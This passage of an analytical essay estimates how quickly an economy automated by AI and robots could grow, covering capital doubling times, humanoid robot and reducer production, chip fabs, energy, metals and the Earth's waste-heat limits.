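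| Maximum share invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Investing more than about 70% doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. In an alternative version, Binder lets consumption grow at a steady rate after the first year. In one case the first doubling takes 3.2 years without lags, so living standards could rise during a fast switch.

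His range of four to five years seems somewhat optimistic. It assumes that plants run around the clock from the beginning, when there would be few robots to staff the night shifts. At current utilisation, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even without lags. Americans also invest only about a fifth of their output. At that share, Binder's model gives just under six years at emergency utilisation. Half-year lags add about a year and a half in the cases above, so a realistic figure with ordinary American saving might be seven years. But the economy will probably have shifted towards automation and capital goods before machines can do everything, and the model leaves out this head start.

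Saving still matters after the switch. If people consume part of every industry's net output and there are no lags, the growth rate is the maximum rate multiplied by the share reinvested. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. The flow of goods and services to people would double at the same pace, making it eight times as large after five years. The 20-month figure appears to leave out construction lags and costlier mining, which would lengthen the doubling time to about 26 months.

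Binder does not predict how much people would save. An arms race could push saving very high, while attractive new consumer goods or fear that a catastrophe would wipe out the returns could push it down. In his model, it takes only a few years for people who save 60 to 80% of output to consume more than people who save less.

### People directed by AI

Physical output might grow substantially before robots are plentiful. Davidson and Hadshar describe a stage in which AI can do most mental work but people still do the physical work. Workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones so that AI systems could watch each task and advise them as they work. The systems could also use this information to redesign production and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that this use of AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

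Davidson and Hadshar multiply three factors. Better guidance doubles what each worker produces, based partly on studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average ones. Better organisation triples output, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers who move into manual jobs double output again. The product is 12, which they round down to about 10. They say they are uncertain about the size of each gain.

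The factors probably overlap, since a firm may be among the best partly because it employs the best workers. A threefold gain from organisation also looks too high compared with the 50% advantage that Binder gives the best firms.

A more serious problem is that workers need equipment and energy. In the Cobb-Douglas economy described earlier, doubling both the number of workers and their individual productivity, with the same equipment, multiplies output by 4^0.65, or about 2.5. Extra shifts on machines that now sit idle at night could add to this. But power and water utilities already run most of the time, so they could not support ten times as much production without years of construction. A twofold or threefold gain is more plausible. That would still rival the first doubling in Binder's model, and it would help the economy build machinery before it had many robots.

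### Who would buy all the output?

A common objection is that machines don't shop. If workers lose their wages, firms lose customers, and nobody will pay for more factories.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a version of this problem for firms that compete in one industry. Suppose AI does a job for 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and people who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost income. Replacing a worker then saves a firm 70% of a wage but cuts the industry's sales by 35% of a wage. The firm keeps the whole saving but shares the lost sales with all its competitors. With many firms, each automates twice as many tasks as would maximise their combined profits.

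This result is a reason to expect too much automation rather than too little. The basic model also holds constant each firm's output and the demand from sources other than workers, so it leaves out a boom in orders for new factories. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem remains when owners spend some of their profits in the industry, but their finding concerns lost profits and wages, not a limit on physical growth.

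*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) considers total demand in the economy, which is the sum of consumption, investment and government spending. The richest fifth of Americans account for an estimated 47 to 65% of consumer spending, and many of them do office work that AI may soon take over. In a scenario that Chen calls a stress test rather than a forecast, AI advances quickly, governments redistribute little, and falling wages could cause a severe contraction by reducing demand.

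Investment could replace much of the lost consumption. In an economy growing as fast as it can, most output is machinery, materials and buildings, bought by expanding firms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that high returns on robots would attract so much outside money that robots could multiply faster than their own earnings would allow. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), capital owners save most of their income, and investment automatically absorbs all savings. The model therefore assumes that demand never falls short, but in an actual recession savers may hold cash while factories stand idle.

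Firms will also stop building factories unless they expect people to eventually want the products. Binder argues that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, before counting new luxuries such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. Output would have to double a little over three times to grow tenfold, so unmet needs are large enough to absorb the extra production during the switch and for some years after it. But people without wages can't buy what they need unless they own some of the machines or receive transfers from those who do.

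Rivalry between states doesn't depend on consumers. Governments could buy weapons, or pay for factories that could later make them. Binder points out that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means producing four times as much, and he expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. The demand objection is therefore more convincing as a warning about recessions during the switch than as a reason physical output could not keep growing.

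### What a planner leaves out

The planner in Binder's model can assign steel to a new factory without anyone paying for it, whereas investors in a market would have to outbid other buyers. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, and thinks factories might even employ more people during the boom. His model keeps consumption from falling, but in a market, those higher prices could leave some households consuming less.

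Finance could also run short. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, note that workers' savings help to pay for automation, which may then reduce the wages those savings come from. They define breakaway as the point where the owners of machines and AI save enough of the income from these assets to pay for further automation themselves.

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and save a tenth, while owners receive 40 and save half. Continued automation needs investment of 25. The owners save only 20, so the other 5 must come from the workers' savings of 6. Further automation might then lower output to 98 while raising the owners' income to 54 and the required investment to 26. The owners, still saving half, now save 27 and no longer need the workers' savings, even though the economy has shrunk. Edhan and Hellman prove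 that this can happen in their model, but they don't estimate how close any real economy is to breakaway.

The planner also knows years in advance what every industry will need. A real machine-tool maker would have to decide whether to expand many times over before it knew whether the robots would work, whether governments would allow them or whether the orders would last. If it waited to find out, its customers would have to wait for their machines.

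Models without these obstacles can produce very fast growth. In GATE, a model of AI and economic growth, a single representative agent makes all the saving and investment decisions. Its default scenario had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which astonished the economists who discuss it in the podcast episode *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics*. The single decision-maker accounts for only part of that figure, which also depends on the model's assumptions about computing and automation.

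Even after AI can do a job, firms need time to adopt it. Chen assumes that adoption follows an S-shaped curve and that firms eventually automate only 80% of the tasks they could, because they have to integrate the systems, check their work and settle who is liable for mistakes. Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay rapid growth, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for predicting when growth will take off, but a four-year delay would roughly double the length of the switch. Binder also expects AI to spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like cars or railways, and notes that people have taken up generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. The comparison fits office work, where firms can start using AI on existing computers, much better than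 physical work, where someone must first build the robots.

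## How fast can robots and chips be built, starting from today's factories?

The world's factories made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If humanoids became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, factories could be making several million a year by the end of 2030. Both estimates come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI. It examines how quickly particular factories and parts suppliers can expand, which Binder's model of 71 industries is too coarse to show. The chips that control the robots are a separate problem because chip factories take much longer to build.

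### How many robots do factories make now?

Denain and Rivière estimate production of five kinds of robot in 2025 and how fast it had grown since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
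| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If production of humanoids kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, so current sales are a poor guide to what employers would order. Sales of quadrupeds are a better guide, because customers already use them for inspection and security. Production of humanoids could still keep growing fast once manufacturers invest in automated production lines, which they have barely begun to do.

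Humanoid production has kept growing at about this pace in 2026, although the counts disagree. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists first-half shipments of 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 from an industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put the country's shipments above 40,000. Smart Analytics Global counted 5,100 in the first half of 2025 (An ninh Thủ đô, *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*, 2026), so by its figures shipments doubled about every six months.

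The two largest makers' own totals fit the lower counts better. Unitree had made about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). AgiBot had made 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Those totals include robots made in earlier years, and the two firms shipped about three quarters of all humanoids in the first half of 2026, by Counterpoint's count. The figure of 40,000 probably includes machines that other counts leave out. Unitree, for example, excludes robots on wheels from its total.

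Few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that over 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 robots between them. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) gives Counterpoint's figure for the third quarter as more than 16,000 shipments, four times the 2025 quarterly average. Theme parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the increase, while factory and warehouse projects were still testing whether the robots could do the job.

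Most of the robots already doing useful work in factories are arms, and their numbers are growing far more slowly. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation expects installations of 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that rate, annual installations would double in about ten years.

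### What happened when demand suddenly jumped

A robot that could replace most manual workers would be in far greater demand than any robot so far. To estimate how manufacturers might respond, Denain and Rivière look at cases where a war suddenly raised demand for a manufactured product. The table shows how many times larger production became each year, before and after demand jumped. The speed-up is the second figure divided by the first.

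| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
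| American and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

American car makers converted their plants to make military goods. This production grew for years, then collapsed as soon as the orders stopped. The synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing, even with enormous government funding. Drone makers began in small workshops and grew to produce more than two million drones a year.

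Denain and Rivière take a speed-up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they consider most comparable, leaving out rubber at the high end and drones at the low end. If production of each kind of robot sped up this much, quadrupeds would double every 5 to 8 months, and arms, wheeled robots and drones every 10 to 16 months.

For humanoids, they assume that growth slows to a doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, when factories are making 200,000 a year. Doubling every nine months means growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 3.5-fold growth, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.5-fold. After three years, production would be:

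200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million a year

200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million a year

Denain and Rivière round this to 10 to 30 million. The upper end looks too high, because production did not grow 5.5-fold a year in any of the six cases. If humanoid production grew at wartime rates, it would reach 1.4 million a year by the end of 2030 at the pace of Soviet tanks, 4.4 million at the pace of American fighters and 18 million at the pace of American tanks.

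We can't easily tell whether robot production would grow faster or slower than wartime production did. Robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more than tanks or shells, so manufacturers would have more money and stronger reasons to remove obstacles to production. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, which a robot company can't do.

### How long a robot factory takes to build

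Tesla's Shanghai car factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Assembling a humanoid robot is similar to assembling a car, so Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months if money were not a constraint. Ten to twelve months is more usual there, and most Western countries need two years or more. In the West, converting an existing car plant is faster than building a new one. Ford, for example, took eight to ten months to switch a large plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles. Much of the time goes on installing and testing the production line rather than putting up the building.

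Output can't grow much faster than its present trend until new factories open. A surge in orders at the end of 2027 would therefore lead to few extra humanoids in 2028, even in China.

The number of factories needed looks manageable. The American company Agility Robotics designed its 70,000-square-foot plant to make 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume that the plant will reach 60% of this target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the figure for cars. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building these factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000. But Agility's plant currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so nobody has shown that a humanoid factory can produce this many robots per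 square foot.

### The shortage of precision reducers

A factory also needs parts. Suppliers already make tens of billions of bearings and seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of those cameras. Some other parts would run short sooner. The world's entire annual supply of torque sensors would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids, and its supply of servo motors would be enough for about 4.5 million.

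The tightest limit comes from reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy arm or leg. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière's reference design uses six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the hips, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about three million of the first kind a year and two million of the second, so either kind alone would limit production to 500,000 humanoids:

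3 million / 6 = 2 million / 4 = 500,000

The real limit is lower because other industries need reducers too. In 2025 this hardly mattered, since the ceiling was about 30 times humanoid makers' output. It is only about eight times their output at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. If shipments kept doubling every six months, they would reach the ceiling in about a year and a half.

Reducer makers can expand because they work to tolerances of micrometres and don't need the ultra-clean rooms that chipmakers use. Chinese firms are already investing heavily, accepting lower profits than their Japanese rivals and working close to the robot makers they supply. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, even without a surge in demand. If demand does surge, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

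Better hands would use up much of that increase. Each hand in Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators, the motorised units that move its joints. If other makers copied this design, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers, including tiny ones that existing suppliers may not be equipped to make. Denain and Rivière reply that warehouses and light manufacturing, the most likely early customers, don't need such dexterity, and that good software has let robots with simple grippers do precise work. This argument is convincing for the first few million robots but less so for full automation, which includes repairing machines, wiring buildings and other jobs that people do with their fingers.

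### Forecasts for the end of 2030

The forecasts assume that demand jumps at the end of 2027 and that money is no constraint. They also assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers carry out the expansion, with little help from the new robots. The figures are yearly production rates at the end of 2030.

| Type of robot | Achievable | Plausible | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
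| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than expected from the wartime comparison because factories and reducer plants take time to build, which would leave only about two years after 2028 for full-speed production. Drone production can increase faster because it doesn't need specially built factories.

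Market researchers, who don't assume a sudden leap in ability, expect far fewer humanoids than Denain and Rivière do. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030, and Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000. These forecasts don't contradict Denain and Rivière's, because they rest on different assumptions about ability.

Even ten million new humanoids a year would increase the world's supply of labour only slowly. If each worked at a person's pace without stopping, a year's production would do the work of 44 million full-time employees. Billions of people do physical work, so this would add at most about 2% to the workforce in a year.

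Trade barriers could slow the expansion further. An ninh Thủ đô reports that Chinese companies ship about 97% of the world's humanoid robots, and that in late July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids, four-legged robots and related parts on security grounds. Countries that refuse Chinese robots would have to build their own robot factories and reducer plants, often where construction is slowest.

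### Why chip production is slow to expand

Chipmakers work to tolerances of nanometres, a thousand times finer than a reducer needs. Advanced AI processors also depend on several industries that have to expand together. The finest circuits need lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. A fabrication plant, or fab, contains these machines and hundreds of others. Building one and getting it to produce enough working chips usually takes years.

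Other plants then do the advanced packaging, which connects the processor and its memory closely enough for data to move quickly between them. The memory comes from separate fabs, and three companies make almost all of the high-speed kind that AI processors use. A shortage at any of these stages delays the finished product, even if the other stages have spare capacity.

Whether chips or reducers would limit robots first depends on how much computing a robot needs. By the figures behind Binder's payback calculation, one chip can run almost four robots, so ten million humanoids would need about 2.7 million chips. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman uses a supply of ten million H100s a year as an illustration. If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing, at the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, those ten million chips would run only 375,000 humanoids, fewer than today's reducers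 would allow. AI systems doing office work would also compete for these chips.

### Would chips stop the economy from doubling every year?

One reader of Binder's work commented that doubling advanced chip output every year with current technology could be difficult, and that this might be the main limit on how fast all physical capital could double. The reader still thought it was unlikely to prevent fairly rapid growth. Binder repeated that chips are a small share of total capital, and added that the economy could make up for long construction times by building more chip factories.

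If a fab takes three years to build, the fabs an economy starts today must be large enough for its size three years from now. At Binder's growth rate of 0.59, that means about six times as much fab construction as if fabs could be built instantly. Data centres account for only about 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so it could commit several times as much to making their chips.

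The reader doubted that extra spending could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling instead of the first. The bottleneck could come later partly because chipmakers can switch production from other products to AI chips. Shulman says that TSMC earned about 6% of its revenue from AI chips in 2023. If revenue is a fair guide to capacity, AI chip production could have doubled four times by displacing phone chips and other products, without TSMC building new factories. This can happen only once, because each increase in AI's share leaves less capacity to switch.

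Binder's argument is sound for an economy that has already been growing quickly for years. It is weaker for the switch from today's economy, because the extra fabs would have to have been ordered three years earlier. While waiting for new fabs, chipmakers could still get more from their existing plants and finish whatever they had already started. Another reader pointed out that the problem may only affect the most advanced chips. Manufacturers can make the chips that run motors and read sensors on older equipment that doesn't use extreme ultraviolet light, so a shortage of ASML's machines would restrict a robot's computing more than the rest of its electronics.

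The number of fabs under construction when the switch begins depends on how much demand chipmakers expect. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argues that ASML and TSMC would expand much faster if they were certain of selling everything at a high profit, but a new factory is a risky investment. In 2023 TSMC expected AI's share of its revenue to rise only into the teens within five years, and worries about falling demand elsewhere were also holding back construction. Shulman thought both companies were underestimating AI.

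The collapse of military orders after the Second World War shows why suppliers are careful. Shulman's explanation probably accounts for much of the slow expansion, but his evidence doesn't show growth as fast as doubling every year. He notes that several companies making complex products have grown by 30% to 50% a year for many years, which means doubling every 1.7 to 2.6 years.

Shulman expects some of the speed-up to come from AI itself. Chip companies struggle to recruit and train skilled staff, and may have to dismiss them if demand falls. AI systems with the skills of the best engineers could ease much of this difficulty by directing ordinary workers until there were enough robots. They could also look for improvements at every stage of production and favour designs that are quick to make over ones that are more efficient in the long run. These gains are plausible, but nobody has measured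 how much time they would save in building a fab or a lithography machine.

### When robots help to build robots

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots building more robots, though they expect this to shorten their timelines after the first few waves of production. Robotic arms already help make other robots. Tesla and the robot maker Figure plan to use robots on their humanoid production lines, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

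Robots would help more by working through the night on building sites, in reducer plants and in the workshops that make machine tools than by replacing the workers who assemble robots. Replacing those workers would not make much difference by itself, because the world has no shortage of people to do the work. Denain and Rivière estimate that building and running enough factories to make ten million humanoids a year would take at most 160,000 people.

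Building factories faster could shorten the doubling time, as the earlier formula for construction lags shows. Suppose factories and their suppliers can together produce equipment each year worth as much as the equipment they already have. If new capacity takes two years to build, production doubles every 20 months. Cutting the construction time to eight months reduces the doubling time to 13 months, and cutting it to three months reduces it to 10. Western countries would therefore gain more from faster construction than China, which already builds quickly.

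For a while, robot production could grow much faster than the rest of the economy. At Binder's price of $30,000 each, making ten million humanoids a year would cost $300 billion, and existing mines, steelworks and power stations could support that output. Making a billion a year would cost $30 trillion, more than ten times the value that American manufacturers added in 2022. Well before that point, robot makers would have to wait for their suppliers to expand, and growth in robot production would slow towards the rate at which the whole industrial economy can grow.

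## Would energy, minerals or waste heat stop the growth?

A shortage of power stations would slow growth without ending it, because an automated economy could build more of them. Nobody can increase the Earth's supply of sunlight or its ability to shed heat, so these limit how large the economy can get on this planet, however slowly it grows. The figures below suggest that giving up fossil fuels would slow growth a good deal and that the supply of metals would hardly slow it. Waste heat or a shortage of land would become a serious problem after between five and ten doublings.

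### Power stations and the grid

In Binder's model of the switch from today's economy, electricity generation doubles in about four years (growth of 19% a year) and then again in two (41% a year). World electricity use has lately grown by 3 or 4% a year, which doubles it in about twenty years.

Data centres already show how the power industry copes with a sudden rise in demand. According to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*, developers are planning hundreds of American data centres that would each draw more than 300 megawatts. Many would draw over a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and developers often expect to finish them in two or three years. *The Rise of AI* finds no precedent for this in the history of electric utilities, whose suppliers and workforce had got used to flat demand. In crowded parts of the American grid, a new power plant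 or data centre can wait years for a connection while the grid operator checks whether existing lines can carry the extra power and, if necessary, builds new ones.

These queues are good evidence that the first doubling would be slow, but weaker evidence about later doublings, because much of the wait comes from studies, permits and backlogs rather than construction. An automated factory could also generate its own power on site, as some data-centre developers already do with gas turbines.

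The robots themselves would need little electricity. Ten million humanoids drawing a kilowatt each would use 10 gigawatts. Smelters, steelworks and data centres would use far more.

### Why rapid growth raises the energy cost of solar panels

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says that today's best solar panels take less than a year to generate the energy used to make them, and about eight months in equatorial deserts. He adds that the payback time is effectively longer for an industry that is expanding quickly, because these figures spread the energy used to build a panel factory over all the panels the factory will ever make.

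Suppose a factory lasts ten years and took 200 units of energy to build. Each year it uses 80 units to make panels that will generate 100 units a year. The usual calculation charges a tenth of the factory to each year's panels:

(80 + 20) / 100 = 1 year

To double its production next year, the industry has to build a second factory this year. Building the panels and factories then takes 280 units of energy for every 100 units a year that the new panels will generate, so the panels need 2.8 years to generate as much energy as was used. Manufacturers could reduce the extra energy use by building lighter factories that wear out sooner.

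Published payback times can also be too short because many studies count a panel's output as the heat a fuel-burning power station would have needed to produce the same electricity, which is often about three times as much energy. That method makes sense for working out how much coal a panel saves, but in an economy without fuel-burning power stations, the payback time should be based on the electricity the panel delivers.

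Fossil fuels have an advantage here because most of their energy comes from the fuel, not the equipment. Binder calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* that the American power sector generates enough electricity in about a month to replace its own plant. The economy he models could double every 7 months with today's energy sources (a growth rate of 1.15 a year) but only every 17 months with solar power (0.48 a year). These rates assume that factories run at emergency utilisation, spend nothing on human workers' needs and never wait for construction.

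Binder concludes that, at today's production costs, an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double. This fits his earlier estimates that electrified economies would grow at a rate of 0.45 to 0.50 a year. Construction lags reduced his main growth rate by about a sixth, and a similar reduction here would give a doubling time of roughly 1.7 years.

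Even that may be optimistic, because Binder's comparison leaves out the extra power lines and backup plants that a real grid would need. He also agreed with a reader that four hours of battery storage would not be enough for a reliable solar supply. On the other hand, the cost of solar equipment has fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1, by Shulman's account. Further progress would narrow the gap between solar power and fossil fuels.

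### Copper, iron and nickel

Miners usually take the richest ore first. As the grade falls, they have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal, so halving the grade roughly doubles the energy and machinery a mine needs. The energy and machinery needed for smelting hardly change, because mills first concentrate the ore to a standard grade.

This matters most for copper. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, so a mine now processes 200 tonnes of rock for every tonne of copper. Miners have extracted about 800 million tonnes of copper so far, and nearly all of it is still in use in buildings, cables and machines. An economy that doubled everything it owns would need about 800 million tonnes more. Reserves, the deposits currently profitable to mine, contain 980 million tonnes.

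Copper reserves grow when prices rise or methods improve, and estimates that include undiscovered deposits reach 5 to 6 billion tonnes. That would cover a fivefold expansion, which would take 3.2 billion tonnes, but not a tenfold one, which would take 7.2 billion. Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains that a mill can sort out, so refiners would have to break down the rock chemically, using perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

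Binder estimates how much more mining equipment each tonne of metal would need as the economy grew, without better technology or substitutes.

| Metal | Economy twice as large | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | below 1.4 times | below 1.4 times | at most 1.4 times |
| Copper | 1.4 times | 2 times | 3.3 times |
| Nickel | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | up to 4 times |

Iron production is cheap to expand because even poor ore is about 30% iron, compared with 65% for the best. Nickel is harder because the richest tenth of nickel deposits holds 1.7% of the world's nickel, while the richest tenth of iron deposits holds 15 to 20% of the world's iron. The estimate for a tenfold economy assumes that companies could collect nickel-rich lumps from the deep ocean floor, which nobody had done commercially by 2025.

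Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. It has 61% of copper's conductivity, so an aluminium cable must be about 1.3 times as thick to carry current as well as a copper one, but it weighs only half as much. Most overhead power lines already use it. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and its main cost is the electricity for smelting, about 15 megawatt-hours a tonne. Replacing 800 million tonnes of copper would take about 400 million tonnes of aluminium and 6,000 terawatt-hours of electricity, under 4% of the energy the world uses in a year. A copper shortage would therefore mostly lead to bulkier equipment and somewhat higher demand for power.

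In Binder's model, poorer ores lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, which lengthens a doubling time of ten and a half months by about eight days. The effect is small because, as Binder notes, mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Its share of what goes into new factories and machines is higher, but still only about 4%.

This result is convincing for the common metals, but an average can hide a shortage of a rare one. The strongest magnets in electric motors often contain dysprosium, which occurs in tiny amounts alongside other rare earth metals. Binder thinks miners might have to extract 50 to 100 tonnes of those metals for each tonne of dysprosium. Magnets without rare earths are about a tenth as strong by the usual measure. The thin solar film that he designed for rapid growth has a similar problem. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, making enough film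 to supply about five times the world's present energy use would take more than the known reserves of caesium and iodine. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other designs could probably do without caesium. Shortages like these would force engineers to spend time redesigning products, but they are unlikely to stop growth altogether.

### When cheap oil runs out

Copper stays in use for decades, but oil burns once. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly another 1,500 billion. Binder estimates that about a third of the oil used so far, or 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and equipment that exist today. If new capital took as much oil as the old, quadrupling the stock would take three times that amount:

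3 × 500 billion = 1,500 billion barrels

That is all the remaining oil, not counting what people burn in cars and aircraft. An economy that doubled every year would quadruple in two years. Oil would cost more to produce well before it ran out, since Middle Eastern fields break even at about $27 a barrel, American shale at $55 and Arctic fields at $90.

The estimate is rough, and a robot economy would not need to copy all the homes and shops that took oil to build. It could also make liquid fuel from coal or natural gas. Gas could support an economy eight to ten times as large as today's, and coal could support a much larger one. But Binder argues that climate damage would limit fossil fuel use before supply did. Oil depletion is therefore mainly a reason to expect the slower, electrified growth rate after the first few doublings.

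### How many doublings does the Earth have room for?

The world uses energy at a rate of about 2×10^13 watts, and sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 2×10^17 watts. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman suggests that people might eventually harvest 5 to 10% of that sunlight, or 1 to 2×10^16 watts. That is 500 to 1,000 times present use, which allows nine or ten doublings of energy use. Each person now alive would have over a million watts, enough to run more than 10,000 robots that each needed as much power as a human body.

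| Doubling time | Time for nine doublings | Time for ten |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (world economy today) | 207 years | 230 years |
| 2 years | 18 years | 20 years |
| 1 year | 9 years | 10 years |
| 3 months | 2.3 years | 2.5 years |

The first doublings would be slower. If the first doubling of energy use took four years, the second two years, and each later one a year, energy use would reach the ceiling in 13 or 14 years. If each later doubling took two years instead, it would take 20 to 22 years.

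A higher energy limit would not prolong growth by much. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. This is three to six times Shulman's figure, but it allows only about two more doublings.

The land needed for solar panels could lower the ceiling. The panels in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre at a sunny site, so covering all the world's land with them would yield at most about 6×10^15 watts. Reaching even Shulman's lower figure would mean covering about half of the Earth's surface, including oceans. He expects panels to become about twice as efficient, but they would still need an area equal to more than four fifths of all land, and he also proposes floating them on the sea. If people were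 willing to cover only a tenth of the land with today's panels, energy use could double about five times.

Output could grow more than energy use if products needed less energy. Metals offer little room for this, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the physical minimum. Computing offers much more. The server in Binder's payback calculation uses about 400 watts to do as much calculation as a human brain does on 20 watts. Computers as efficient as the brain could do about twenty times as much work with the same power, enough for four more doublings.

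### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, whatever they use it for. Nuclear power could avoid the need for so much land, but Shulman warns that the heat from enough reactors would eventually boil the oceans. Serious trouble would start long before that. The Earth's surface covers about 5.1×10^14 square metres, so 10^16 watts of new heat spread evenly over it would come to

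10^16 / (5.1×10^14) ≈ 20 watts per square metre

The greenhouse gases people have added to the atmosphere trap a little over 3 watts per square metre, so removing all of them would offset less than a fifth of the new heat. Climate scientists expect a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps nearly 4 watts, to warm the planet by about 3°C in the long run. If the climate responded in proportion, 20 watts would warm it by about 15°C. Such a large extrapolation is unreliable, but it is enough to rule out reaching Shulman's ceiling with nuclear power.

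Today's energy use releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre. A safer limit of 1 watt, about a third of the present warming effect of added greenhouse gases, would allow only 25 times today's energy use, or fewer than five doublings. Fusion and power beamed down from satellites would face the same limit.

Solar panels on the ground add less heat because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. A panel turns part of that energy into electricity, which becomes heat later and often somewhere else. The added heat comes from sunlight that the ground would have reflected but the darker panel absorbs. Suppose the ground reflects 20% of the light and the panel 10%, at a site that receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre. Each square metre of panel then adds 20 watts of heat while supplying 40 watts of electricity. A typical nuclear plant would release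 about 120 watts of heat to supply the same electricity.

The advantage depends on where the panels go. Over pale desert sand that reflects 40% of the light, the same panel would add 60 watts, half as much as the nuclear plant. Over dark ocean it would add hardly any, and over snow or ice it would add the most. Solar power on the scale Shulman describes could still change the climate considerably, unless people made other surfaces more reflective to compensate.

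### Moving industry into space

Shulman proposes moving part of the economy off the planet to get around these limits. He estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as the Earth does. Computing would be the easiest industry to move, because computers in orbit could send results such as drug designs to Earth by radio, which isn't possible for physical goods such as houses.

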